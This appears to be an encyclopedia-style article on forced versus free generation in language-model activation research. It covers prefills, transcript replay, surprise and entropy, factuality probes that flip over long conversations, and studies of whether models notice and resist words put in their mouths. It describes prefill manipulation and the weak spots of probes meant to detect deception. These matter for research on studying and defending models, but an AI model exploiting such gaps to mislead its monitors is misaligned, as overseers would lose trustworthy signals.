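# Forced and Free Generation in Experiments on Language Model Activations

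## What it means to force a model's output

In forced generation, an experimenter picks some or all of the words in a language model's answer. In free generation, the model samples every word from its own unmodified probabilities. Forcing is common in research on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A researcher studying which activations accompany dishonesty might write a false answer for the model and record the activations that go with it. Those activations may not resemble the ones behind a false answer that the model gives on its own. How similar the two are depends on how the model turns text into activations, and activations into more text.

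### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the same loop of predicting, appending and repeating. Some researchers always take the most probable token instead, which they call greedy decoding. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

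$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.98 has a surprise of 0.02 nats, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 nats. Entropy, $H=-\sum p\log p$, measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. It is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability evenly between two.

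The models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information across positions, with each position receiving information from earlier tokens but not later ones. A second step then transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and the top-layer activation at the last position yields the probabilities for the next token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 3-4B, a small model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 34,000 activations.

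Researchers mostly study activations with three tools. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property from activations. For example, researchers can record activations on true and false statements, fit a weight for each number in the vector, and use those weights to score new activations. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The other two tools test for use. Activation patching replaces part of the activations in one run with values from another run, and steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) could easily decode a model's output entropy from its activations, but steering along that representation hardly changed the entropy.

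### The forms of control

An experimenter can take control of a run in several ways.

- A prefill is text that the experimenter places at the start of, or inside, the model's own turn, for the model to continue. The answer to "Did you run the tests?" might begin "Yes, they all passed", whatever the model had actually done.
- In a transcript replay, the researcher runs the model over a finished conversation to record its activations. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct process answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models.
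- Edited reasoning changes the steps that a model writes before its answer. The experimenter turns "7 × 8 = 56" into "7 × 8 = 54" and lets the model carry on.
- For a forced yes/no answer, the experimenter puts "Yes" after a question in one run and "No" in another, and records the activations on that single word.
- Constrained decoding blocks some tokens at each step so that the output fits a format. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, used a system that writes three branches of reasoning, a merged version and an answer. The software allows only the section markers that fit this order, and closes a branch by force at 768 tokens.
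- Altered activations leave the text alone and change the model's internal state by patching or steering. The model may still sample its tokens, but from modified probabilities, so this is not free generation.

Text is on-policy if the model under study sampled it in the same context, and off-policy otherwise. Prefills and edits are normally off-policy, while a replay can be either. Engineers also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense, for the phase in which a model processes its whole input in one pass before it starts to generate, as in *InfoFlow KV* (2026).

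### Activations depend on the tokens, whoever chose them

Apart from altered activations, all of these methods work through the tokens, and this limits what they can do. Sampling happens outside the network. The model computes probabilities, a random draw picks a token, and only the identity of that token goes back in. The network receives no record of whether a random draw or an experimenter picked it, and everything that follows is fixed arithmetic with fixed weights. One can therefore write the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ as

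$$h_t^{(\ell)}=f_\ell(w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_t$ are the tokens so far. There is no term for the author. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states this as a lemma about keys and values, the vectors that a model stores for each past token to save itself recomputing them: they contain no information beyond what is in the tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) adds that later tokens never change the activations at earlier positions. So if a model freely writes a 500-token answer and a researcher later replays those tokens after the same prompt, the replay reproduces the activations of the original run.

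In practice, the match is exact except for rounding differences. Computers store numbers at finite precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a replay that processes all tokens at once adds numbers in a different order from a run that generates tokens one by one. Lorup measured the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. On 12 texts, feeding the model's own tokens back to it one at a time gave keys and values bit-for-bit identical to the originals in all 48 layers. This tests the principle directly, because the model chose the tokens in one run and was given them in the other. Processing the tokens in a single pass, on 200 texts, gave a median difference of about 1.2% in the 16-bit format BF16 and 0.0004% in the 32-bit format FP32.

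A difference of that size probably matters little to a probe, but it can matter a good deal to an experiment that lets the model continue from the replayed text. In Lorup's BF16 runs, 166 of 200 continuations departed from the original, typically after about 88 tokens, although the number of correct answers barely changed (93 against 95). None departed in FP32. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared runs with and without stored keys and values in three other models. Every pair of texts diverged within 128 tokens at 16 bits, and none did at 32 bits, though the 32-bit check covered only 32 tokens. Qasim and colleagues found no differing tokens in a similar comparison on six models, but they generated just 30 tokens per run, which may be too few for rounding errors to change which token is chosen. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains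 that the number of requests a server handles together has a similar effect, and none of this noise depends on where the tokens came from.

Forcing a token does not itself change the activations, but it can still bias a study because it affects which sequences the researcher examines and how well each token fits the model's earlier predictions. Suppose that a model, when asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.001. If it generates freely, it will answer "Sydney" about once in a thousand runs. If the researcher writes "Sydney" as the answer, it appears in every run. The activations on that word are the same in both cases, but a thousand forced answers contain a thousand tokens with a surprise of 6.9 nats, while a thousand free answers contain about one. Models represent something like this quantity internally. G. and Lindsey found a representation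 of surprise that affects how confident later predictions are, and models also respond measurably to text they did not generate.

The principle fails only when the replay differs from the original run. Many chat models write reasoning that the user never sees and that software removes from the saved conversation, so a replay of the visible text lacks tokens that every later activation depended on. A missing system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) causes the same problem. If a researcher steers a model, saves the text and replays it without the steering, the replay gives an unsteered model's activations on text that a steered model wrote.

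*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that changing a model's activations can change its behaviour even when the preceding tokens stay fixed. The researchers prefilled a word into an answer by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, then asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word. The model tended to apologise and say the word was an accident. But when they injected a vector for the word into the activations *before* the prefill, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and make up an explanation for why it had come to mind. The text up to the question was the same in both conditions, so a researcher with only that text could not have told them apart.

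### Before a token and after it

The same experiment points to a distinction between two sets of activations that is easy to miss when recording over a whole transcript. The model computes the probabilities for a token from the activations just before it, which we can call the decision state. The activations on the token itself, once the model has processed it, are the reading state. A forced token also has a decision state before it, but the probabilities computed from that state may have been higher for a different token, and forcing the token does not change the state.

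The researcher wrote "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, but the model's probability for "Canberra" at the decision state was 0.98, so whatever process leads a model to mislead people did not take place in this run. The reading state may well encode that "Sydney" is wrong, because the model has learned some geography. A probe that compares activations on "Sydney" with activations on "Canberra" can detect this, which makes it a detector of false statements in text. If a system prompt instead tells the model to mislead the user, and the model writes "Sydney" freely, the wrong answer is already probable before the word appears. A lie detector needs to find what made the answer probable, and the forced run has no example of this.

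Sampling the false answer instead of forcing it does not by itself add a decision to deceive. In the one free run in a thousand in which the model draws "Sydney" by chance after the plain question, the activations are exactly those of the forced run. The decision depends on a context that makes the false answer likely.

A model's state while it reads forced text can still carry traces of its earlier decision, because later positions draw on earlier ones. With open-ended prompts, G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models (those trained further, usually to act as assistants) largely settle on a topic before the first token of the answer. A prefill on a different topic made the next predictions less certain. The prefilled text alone, however, would not show a researcher what the model had been about to write.

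*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises a related concern about the data used to train activation oracles, which are language models that learn to interpret another model's activations, in part by predicting which tokens come next. On ordinary web text, the preceding words are often enough to predict those tokens, so the oracle can do well without learning much about what the other model represents. Replacing the web text with on-policy reasoning raised the oracle's benchmark score modestly, from 0.244 to 0.274 over three training runs, but the explanation for the gain is still a hypothesis.

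### Why researchers force outputs, and where the practice comes from

Free generation is often impractical. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 runs, collecting a thousand examples takes about ten million runs, but a researcher can write the thousand examples instead. Forcing also lets researchers build matched pairs. If the same question is followed by "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other, the question cannot explain a difference in activations. Another laboratory can also replay a forced transcript and get the same activations up to rounding, whereas sampling again from the same prompt usually produces different text.

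Forcing a model's output began as a training method. Williams and Zipser described teacher forcing in 1989 for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives the true next token of a given text, regardless of its own prediction. When it later generates text, it has to build on its own output, including any mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls the resulting problem exposure bias, because training has exposed the network only to correct words. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposes choosing at random, at each training step, whether to feed in the true token or the network's own, and using the network's own tokens more often as training goes on.

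In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the first network's hidden states and outputs whether it was running on forced tokens or on its own. The first network learned both to predict text and to fool the discriminator, so that its hidden states would behave alike in both modes. In a voice synthesis network trained with ordinary teacher forcing, the hidden states from the two modes occupied clearly separate regions by step 500. With the new method the regions largely overlapped, and the average distance between forced and free hidden states fell from 22.8 to 16.4. The benefits for text were small. Prediction error on character-level text fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took three times as long, and word-level text showed no difference. The separation is consistent with the principle that activations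 depend only on the tokens, because each hidden state was still a function of the tokens up to that point and the free-running network had produced sequences unlike those it had trained on.

Researchers later disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) argued that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by a standard that people usually leave unstated. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) counted studies on both sides and gave mathematical and experimental evidence that errors do accumulate in models trained with teacher forcing.

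For research on activations, the concern is the opposite. In 2016, the network had been trained on forced text, and its own output was unlike its training data. A probe study is usually meant to show how a model behaves when it writes freely, and forced text may be out-of-distribution for that setting, meaning unlike the inputs or activations that normally occur there.

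## How activations differ on text the model did not write

One way to test whether forced text is unusual for a model is to compare how it processes its own answers and answers from elsewhere. G. and Lindsey did this in *From Simulation to Enaction*, mainly by measuring the entropy (H) of the model's next-token predictions. A chat model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own side of a chat and 1.74 nats on web text. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so these medians correspond to 1.02 tokens for the chat and 5.7 for the web text.

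Authorship cannot explain all of that gap, because the comparison also changes the format and the source. Chats have markers that show who is speaking, which web pages lack. Web pages also come from many writers and cover many subjects, which makes them hard for anyone to predict.

### Entropy on a model's own answers

A second experiment removed most of these differences. Five instruct models (models trained to follow instructions in a chat) answered the same 20 prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and each model then read all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were that one model wrote more predictable prose than the others, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

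A model's own tokens are naturally unsurprising to it, because it samples likely tokens more often. Its entropy, however, need not be lower on its own text, because the model computes entropy before the next token arrives, using only the text so far. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, do not show lower entropy on their own text. When the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continued web text by sampling from its unmodified probabilities, its entropy stayed roughly flat. It fell only when the researchers sharpened the probabilities so that likely tokens came up more often.

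The advantage for a model's own text also grows with model size, from about zero at 2 billion parameters (the learned weights of the network) to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. These figures cannot simply be subtracted from the 0.02 and 1.74 nats, which come from a different comparison, but they suggest that format and subject matter account for much of the gap between chat and web text.

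To see where the effect comes from, G. and Lindsey looked at successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. Two methods were enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Both methods are off-policy, so a model apparently does not need to practise on its own output to treat that output differently, which surprised G. and Lindsey. They suggest, but have not confirmed, that training makes the model more confident on assistant-style text, that its answers then contain more unsurprising tokens, and that these tokens make it more confident still. Their prompts were simple, and the models they compared were well behind the frontier.

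### Surprise and entropy in the activations

Entropy is a property of a model's output, but probes work on activations, so G. and Lindsey looked for the same difference inside the model. They sorted activations by a quantity such as the surprise of the token just read, divided them into bins, and averaged the activations in each bin. These averages trace a curve in activation space. They then compared the curves for assistant turns the model had written with those for assistant turns from elsewhere, using the same model and chat format. For both surprise and entropy, the two sets of averages lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

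Surprise on foreign text lies along different directions from surprise on the model's own text, rather than just having a higher value along the same direction. This matters for linear probes because a probe's score is the dot product of its weights with an activation, and orthogonal directions have a dot product of zero. If the weights lie in the subspace that carries surprise on foreign text, the averages that carry surprise on the model's own text will barely change the score.

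The result is about averages, and individual activations may overlap more than the averages do. The model was also rarely uncertain in its own chat text (the entropy bins for that text ended at 0.93 nats), so the two curves cover different ranges. The result is consistent with the rule that identical tokens give identical activations, because the two kinds of turn contained different tokens.

G. and Lindsey also compared the instruct model's directions for eight related quantities with the base model's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. On web text, the two models' directions were still close, with similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. On the instruct model's own chat text, all eight similarities were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. For six of the eight, the averages kept much the same relative arrangement,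 so those curves had mostly rotated. The web and chat texts differ in format as well as in who wrote them, so this comparison is weaker evidence about forcing than the comparison between assistant turns the model wrote and ones it didn't.

Not all of these representations affect what the model does. Steering activations towards the averages for high surprise raised the model's output entropy, and steering towards those for low surprise lowered it. Steering with the entropy averages had almost no effect, as mentioned earlier. Moving across their full range of 0.93 nats changed output entropy by 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text, whereas a fully causal representation would have changed it by about 0.93. The steering tests used only eight to ten contexts each, but the difference between the two results is large.

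### How one surprising token changes the next prediction

If the model acts on its representation of surprise, a forced token can change later activations by being unlikely. One can say exactly how forced and free tokens differ in this respect. When the model samples from its own probabilities $P$, the average surprise of the next token equals the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\sum_w P(w)\,\bigl(-\log P(w)\bigr)=H$$

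The excess surprise $S-H$ therefore averages zero over freely generated text, but an experimenter who picks the tokens can give it almost any value. In the Canberra example, suppose the probability left over from "Canberra" (0.98) and "Sydney" (0.001) falls on one other word. The entropy is then about 0.10 nats. "Canberra" is less surprising than average, with an excess of −0.08 nats, while "Sydney" has an excess of 6.8 nats, or 67 times the entropy.

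G. and Lindsey measured what such a token does to the next prediction. They fixed a context and recorded the entropy $H$, then added a single token from one of 20 ranks in the model's own probabilities, ranging from the most likely token to less likely but plausible ones. They then recorded the new entropy $H'$. Because the context never changed, only the added token could explain the difference. The results fitted a straight line:

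$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The slope $a$ was about the same for an instruct model in a chat, the same model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. In all three cases, a surprising token makes the model less certain about what follows, so this response probably comes from the original training on text rather than assistant training. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat format. This means that in a chat the model becomes more certain with each token, even when the tokens are exactly as surprising as its predictions imply, and a surprising forced token works against that trend.

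This gives one way that forced text can change activations. The experimenter's token is less likely than one the model would have sampled, the model represents the surprise, and its later predictions become less certain. It also suggests that the effect should be smaller when the model assigns the forced text about the same probability as its own. The same reasoning applies to greedy decoding, because the surprise of the most probable token is never greater than the entropy of the prediction. A greedy transcript is therefore less surprising on average than a freely sampled one, so it isn't a neutral substitute for free generation either.

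The experiment added one token at a time, each from the model's own ranking, which is very different from replaying a whole answer in another voice. G. and Lindsey also do not know how the surprise representation alters entropy, or what else contributes.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) measured surprise over longer passages. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant and answered a question about looking at the stars. The model then read each answer twice, once under the original system prompt and once under a prompt that described it as a helpful assistant. Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt. By token 80 the gap had narrowed. These averages include every token from the first, so surprise on the later tokens must have fallen faster than the averages suggest. The model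 had written every word itself, and the text was off-policy only because the original instructions were missing. Where in a forced passage a researcher records activations may therefore matter a good deal.

### A planned topic and a prefill that breaks it

Surprise does not explain every effect of starting the model's answer for it. The earlier finding that a prefill on a different topic makes a model less certain comes from eight pairs of prompts, each with an open version and a specific one. One pair consisted of "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and a request to describe haggis. G. and Lindsey took the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after both prompts. These words were on-policy after the specific prompt but off-policy after the open one.

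The researchers then let the model continue ten times in each case and measured entropy from token 6 to token 300. The instruct model was less certain after the open prompt in all eight pairs. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a topic narrows down a text that could have been about anything. The base model's 50 answers to each open prompt had covered many topics, so haggis would have been an unlikely choice for it too. The two models probably differ because the instruct model had already settled on an answer, and the prefill replaced the first few words without changing that plan.

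G. and Lindsey found evidence that the model keeps this plan at the tokens of the user's message. When asked, models can sometimes report that an answer began with words they did not write. After the model had finished an answer, the researchers replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message with those from the paired prompt, and the report changed. For example, when the open prompt was followed by a haggis prefill, swapping in the stored values from the haggis prompt made the model stop reporting a prefill. The researchers then split the effect of the swap into a part in the subspace for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The remainder alone reproduced the whole change in the report, while the surprise part alone had no effect on it. So the model compares its plan with the finished text through a mechanism that does not depend on surprise. Forced text could conflict with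 the plan even if the model assigned each word a high probability.

### The earlier search for a self-recognition vector

Researchers looked for a representation of authorship before they looked at surprise. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed Llama3-8b-Instruct a text and asked whether it was the author. They collected 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which the model had answered correctly both times, and computed a vector from the average difference in activations. Adding this vector around layer 16 could make the model claim to have written any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any text. When they removed the vector's direction from the activations, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%.

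The model was weak at recognising its own writing. On single texts it was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset. When shown two texts and asked which was its own, it still beat chance against human writing after the researchers equalised the lengths, but it could barely tell its writing from that of other chat models. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and the chat model's own texts activated it slightly more than human ones even in the base model, which could not do the task. The vector seems to respond at least partly to the general style of an AI assistant, which another assistant's text would share.

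Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the model was claiming to have written texts just because they were easy to predict. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, would have been a useful clue, but its correlation with the model's judgments never exceeded 0.16. This fits the finding by G. and Lindsey that explicit reports do not depend on surprise. G. also found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has very low entropy when reading well-known memorised passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but still correctly denies having written them.

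But G. also reports a result that is harder to reconcile with a clean separation. Steering the same model along a direction for entropy moved its probability of claiming a summary as its own from about 0.05 to 0.99, whoever had written it. Most of this effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary never made the model claim a human's text. In this task the model judged a summary that the user had shown it, while in the prefill experiment it judged the opening of its own answer. A model may well use surprise for the first task and a stored plan for the second. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that comparison with earlier intentions might explain self-recognition in general, but a model has no stored plan for a summary that it wrote in another conversation.

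### Factuality over replayed conversations

These differences all concern how well a text fits the model's predictions or plans. Most researchers who force text are studying something else, such as whether a model represents a claim as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined that kind of representation and found that it made little difference who had written the conversation.

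They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. After a conversation, they asked the model a yes/no question and supplied the answer themselves, "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other. They recorded the activations on the answer token and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. To sum up how well the probe separated the answers to a set of questions, they used a margin score:

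$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe scores false answers higher than factual ones on average.

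Lampinen and colleagues tested a probe trained on plain questions by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few exchanges, the probe's margin between true and false answers turned negative. The direction had probably tracked the answer that the situation called for, which in ordinary chats is also the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the true answers still labelled as factual, to find a direction that would still identify true answers when the expected answer is reversed.

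Even this more robust direction flipped over longer conversations. The researchers replayed two scripts that Gemma had not written, changing the names so that the user appeared to be talking to Gemma. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, so the probe scored the false answers as the factual ones. Gemma's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to zero on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

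This means the probe could be tracking surprise. By the end of the chakra conversation, the model predicts the false answer, so the true answer is surprising and a probe that tracked surprise would flip as well. The opposite-day training gives some protection, because the true answer is usually unexpected there too, but how much depends on how well one short prompt represents a long and strange conversation.

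In the test most relevant to forcing, the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation on-policy, with Gemma writing its own replies, and found what they call qualitatively similar changes. The comparison is loose because it covers only one conversation, and the text differed on both sides. The researchers had to alter some of the user's messages where Gemma's replies did not lead to the next line of the script. They also supplied the final "Yes" or "No" in both versions. The comparison therefore shows that scripted replies and the model's own can have similar effects on how the model processes an answer, but not that a forced answer resembles one the model generates itself.

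Some other experiments separate authorship from role more cleanly. Lampinen and colleagues put science-fiction stories in the model's turn, as replies to a user who had asked for one. The factuality margin changed much less than it had with the chakra script. Authorship cannot explain the difference, because another model had written the stories and Gemma had not written the script either. The researchers think it matters whether the conversation shows the model itself playing a part or telling an openly fictional story. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was taking.

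How to interpret these findings remains open. The essay *When role playing do models believe what they say* examines whether a persona changes a model's internal representations of truth or only its outputs. Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the representations change to fit a role while the model's underlying knowledge stays the same.

### Whether the two findings agree

At first sight the two studies pull in opposite directions. G. and Lindsey found nearly orthogonal representations for a model's own text and foreign text, while Lampinen and colleagues found much the same pattern in a replayed conversation and an on-policy one. Part of the explanation is that the margin score cannot detect some of the changes that forcing might cause. Suppose that a foreign conversation shifts the activations on both answers by the same vector $v$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then adds $w\cdot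 v$ to both scores, and the subtraction removes it:

$$(\phi^{+}+w\cdot v)-(\phi^{-}+w\cdot v)=\phi^{+}-\phi^{-}$$

Something similar happened in the replayed consciousness conversation, where every answer, true or false, moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. Such a shift does not change the margin, but it would affect a detector that flags anything below a fixed score.

Timing may also matter. G. found that the extra surprise on text in an unexpected voice shrinks over several dozen tokens, and the factuality probe was applied after whole conversations, when the model had had plenty of time to adjust. But timing cannot be the full explanation, because the haggis prefill still raised average entropy over the next 300 tokens.

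The simplest way to reconcile the studies is to suppose that forcing mainly changes features that track how well the text fits the model's predictions, and leaves features for topic and role mostly unchanged. This is an inference, because G. and Lindsey did not track factuality, Lampinen and colleagues did not measure surprise, and neither study compared both kinds of feature on the same texts.

Research on message roles gives this inference some support. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short, neutral text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. In one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, this was true at all 64 layers, and the difference between the assistant and user versions was as large in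 the last third of the message as in the first. Since the model had not written any of the text, the difference comes from the text's place in the assistant message, and a prefill should show it just as a freely written answer does.

The special mark on the assistant's turn can depend on small formatting details. The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out in runs without written reasoning, the assistant version was distinct at only 9 of the 64 layers. A researcher who replays a conversation without such a block may therefore lose a role feature that is unrelated to who wrote the words. In the other 12 models, the assistant's turn had no special mark.

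Some researchers use forced text to isolate the effect of the role a model plays. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model first writes an answer under a neutral system prompt, then reads that answer under two contrasting prompts that describe different speakers. The researchers average the activations over the answer for each prompt and subtract one average from the other. Because the words are identical, the difference cannot come from the answer's content. Free generation would not allow this control because the two speakers would have given different answers.

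However, the subtraction may not remove surprise. A neutral answer may be likely from one speaker and unlikely from the other, in which case the resulting vector would reflect both role and surprise. In practice, text that belongs to a different role is often also text that the model did not expect. Across 22 personas, G. found a correlation of 0.73 between how far a persona's activations lay from the default assistant's and how much better the persona predicted its own writing than the assistant did.

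The topic a probe detects may also depend on where it is applied. The model forced to begin with "Haggis is" went on to write about haggis, but its earlier plan was still available in the activations at the user's message. A probe on the answer would probably detect haggis, as it would in a freely written answer about haggis. A probe on the state just before the answer might instead detect the food the model had been about to choose.

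*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) argues against treating activations during generation as a simple extension of those on the prompt, because the model itself produces more and more of the context as it writes. Forcing keeps that context in the model's turn but changes how it is produced. A researcher could test the inference by having another model reword a model's own answers without changing the topic, claims or tone, then putting both versions in the assistant's turn after the same prompts. If the inference is right, the two versions should differ along the directions for surprise, but probes for factuality and role should give similar results on both.

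## Whether models notice and resist words put in their mouths

When researchers made a model begin an answer with "Haggis is", the model could sometimes report that the opening was not its own. If models do this more widely, forced text can also affect an experiment because the model may disown or dispute the text instead of continuing it.

Detection means that the model says it did not write the text. Resistance means that the model returns to the answer it would usually give. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a model prefers indie games to blockbusters, and an experimenter starts its answer with a few lines praising blockbusters. The model might continue the praise and later deny having written the opening, which is detection without resistance. Or it might write "Actually, I'd pick indie games" and later claim the whole answer as its own, which is resistance without detection.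 To measure both, a researcher has to read the answer and also ask the model whether it wrote the opening.

### A test built on trivial preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured whether models notice words put in their mouths and whether they resist them. They avoided harmful text in their main test because a model's training to refuse such text could also lead it to back away. For example, a model made to say that it wants to take over the world may retract the statement for that reason alone.

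The researchers instead used low-stakes questions, such as whether tea is better than coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them, and removing duplicates left about 1,500. The researchers asked the model under test each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model made the same choice every time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions passed. Without this filter, a model that abandoned the inserted position might just have had no consistent preference.

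The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

- In the model's reasoning, they wrote a passage that leaned towards one option and stopped in the middle of a sentence, so that the model had to finish the thought before answering.
- At the start of the answer, they wrote about 25 words in favour of one option, also cut off mid-sentence.
- In an earlier turn, they wrote a complete answer, followed by a message from the user asking for a final choice.

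The inserted text could oppose the model's usual choice (opposite direction) or support it (same direction). Somebody has tampered with the conversation in both cases, but only opposite-direction text conflicts with what the model would have said. If a model reacts equally to both, it is probably responding to something other than the opinion in the text.

In the main experiments, the model under test had written the inserted text itself, after being told to argue for a given option. The text was off-policy because those instructions did not appear in the conversation. After the model finished responding, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

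### Detection and resistance in Claude Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of opposite-direction insertions in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, and 9% of those in an earlier turn. It never disowned text that it had written normally. Wang and colleagues combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rate on inserted text and the success rate on the model's own text:

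$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{P(\text{“not me”}\mid\text{inserted})+P(\text{“me”}\mid\text{own})}{2}$$

With 35% detection and no false positives, balanced accuracy is (0.35 + 1.00)/2, or 67.5%. The published figure for inserted reasoning is 67.6% because the detection rate was slightly above 35%. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%. A model that detected 85% of insertions but also answered "not me" for half of its own text would score 67.5% too, so it helps to know the false positive rate separately. Opus 4.5 missed most insertions, but its "not me" answers were reliable in this test.

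The model resisted inserted reasoning, returning to its usual choice, in 48.6% of trials. It did so without flagging the text in 25% of trials and, by subtraction, flagged the text as well in about 24%. In another 11% it flagged the text but followed it anyway, which leaves about 40% in which it followed the text without flagging it. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer instead, the model flagged it but followed it in 28% of trials, and returned to its usual choice without flagging it in 12%.

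Across models, kinds of insertion and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so a model's detection score barely predicts how much it will resist. However, that correlation compares averages, and the two behaviours can still be correlated across trials within one model. Based on the figures for inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 reverted in about two-thirds of the trials where it flagged the text and in just under 40% of the others.

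Detection varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of insertions in its reasoning, while four of the eight models tested flagged almost none. Detection also depended on how the researchers asked. When they let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposite-direction reasoning rose to 96%. When they asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering, its accuracy fell below the standard result in every condition. A warning in the system prompt raised both detection and resistance, but it also made the model more likely to abandon its position after an untampered earlier turn, from 1% of trials to 12%. The 9–35% figure therefore reflects one way of asking and probably underestimates what the model can detect.

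### Style affects detection and disagreement affects resistance

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its opinion and arguments. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so an odds ratio of 4.7 would correspond to a rise in detection rate from 20% to about 54%.

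Rewording by another model multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Opus 4.5, 5.7 in Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no measurable effect in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Switching from same-direction to opposite-direction text multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.7 in Opus 4.5. The same switch multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32.4 in all eight models, while rewording had little consistent effect on resistance.

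The effect of direction on resistance is partly what we would expect from any model with stable preferences. Such a model can resist opposite-direction text by answering the question as usual, without recognising that the text was inserted. To resist same-direction text, it would have to abandon a choice it had made seven times out of seven, even though the inserted text gives a new argument for that choice. In line with this explanation, Opus 4.5's resistance rose steeply with how consistently it had made a choice beforehand, but its detection hardly changed.

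On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy on detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. When the model objected openly, it usually called the question loaded or described its earlier answer as its own mistake.

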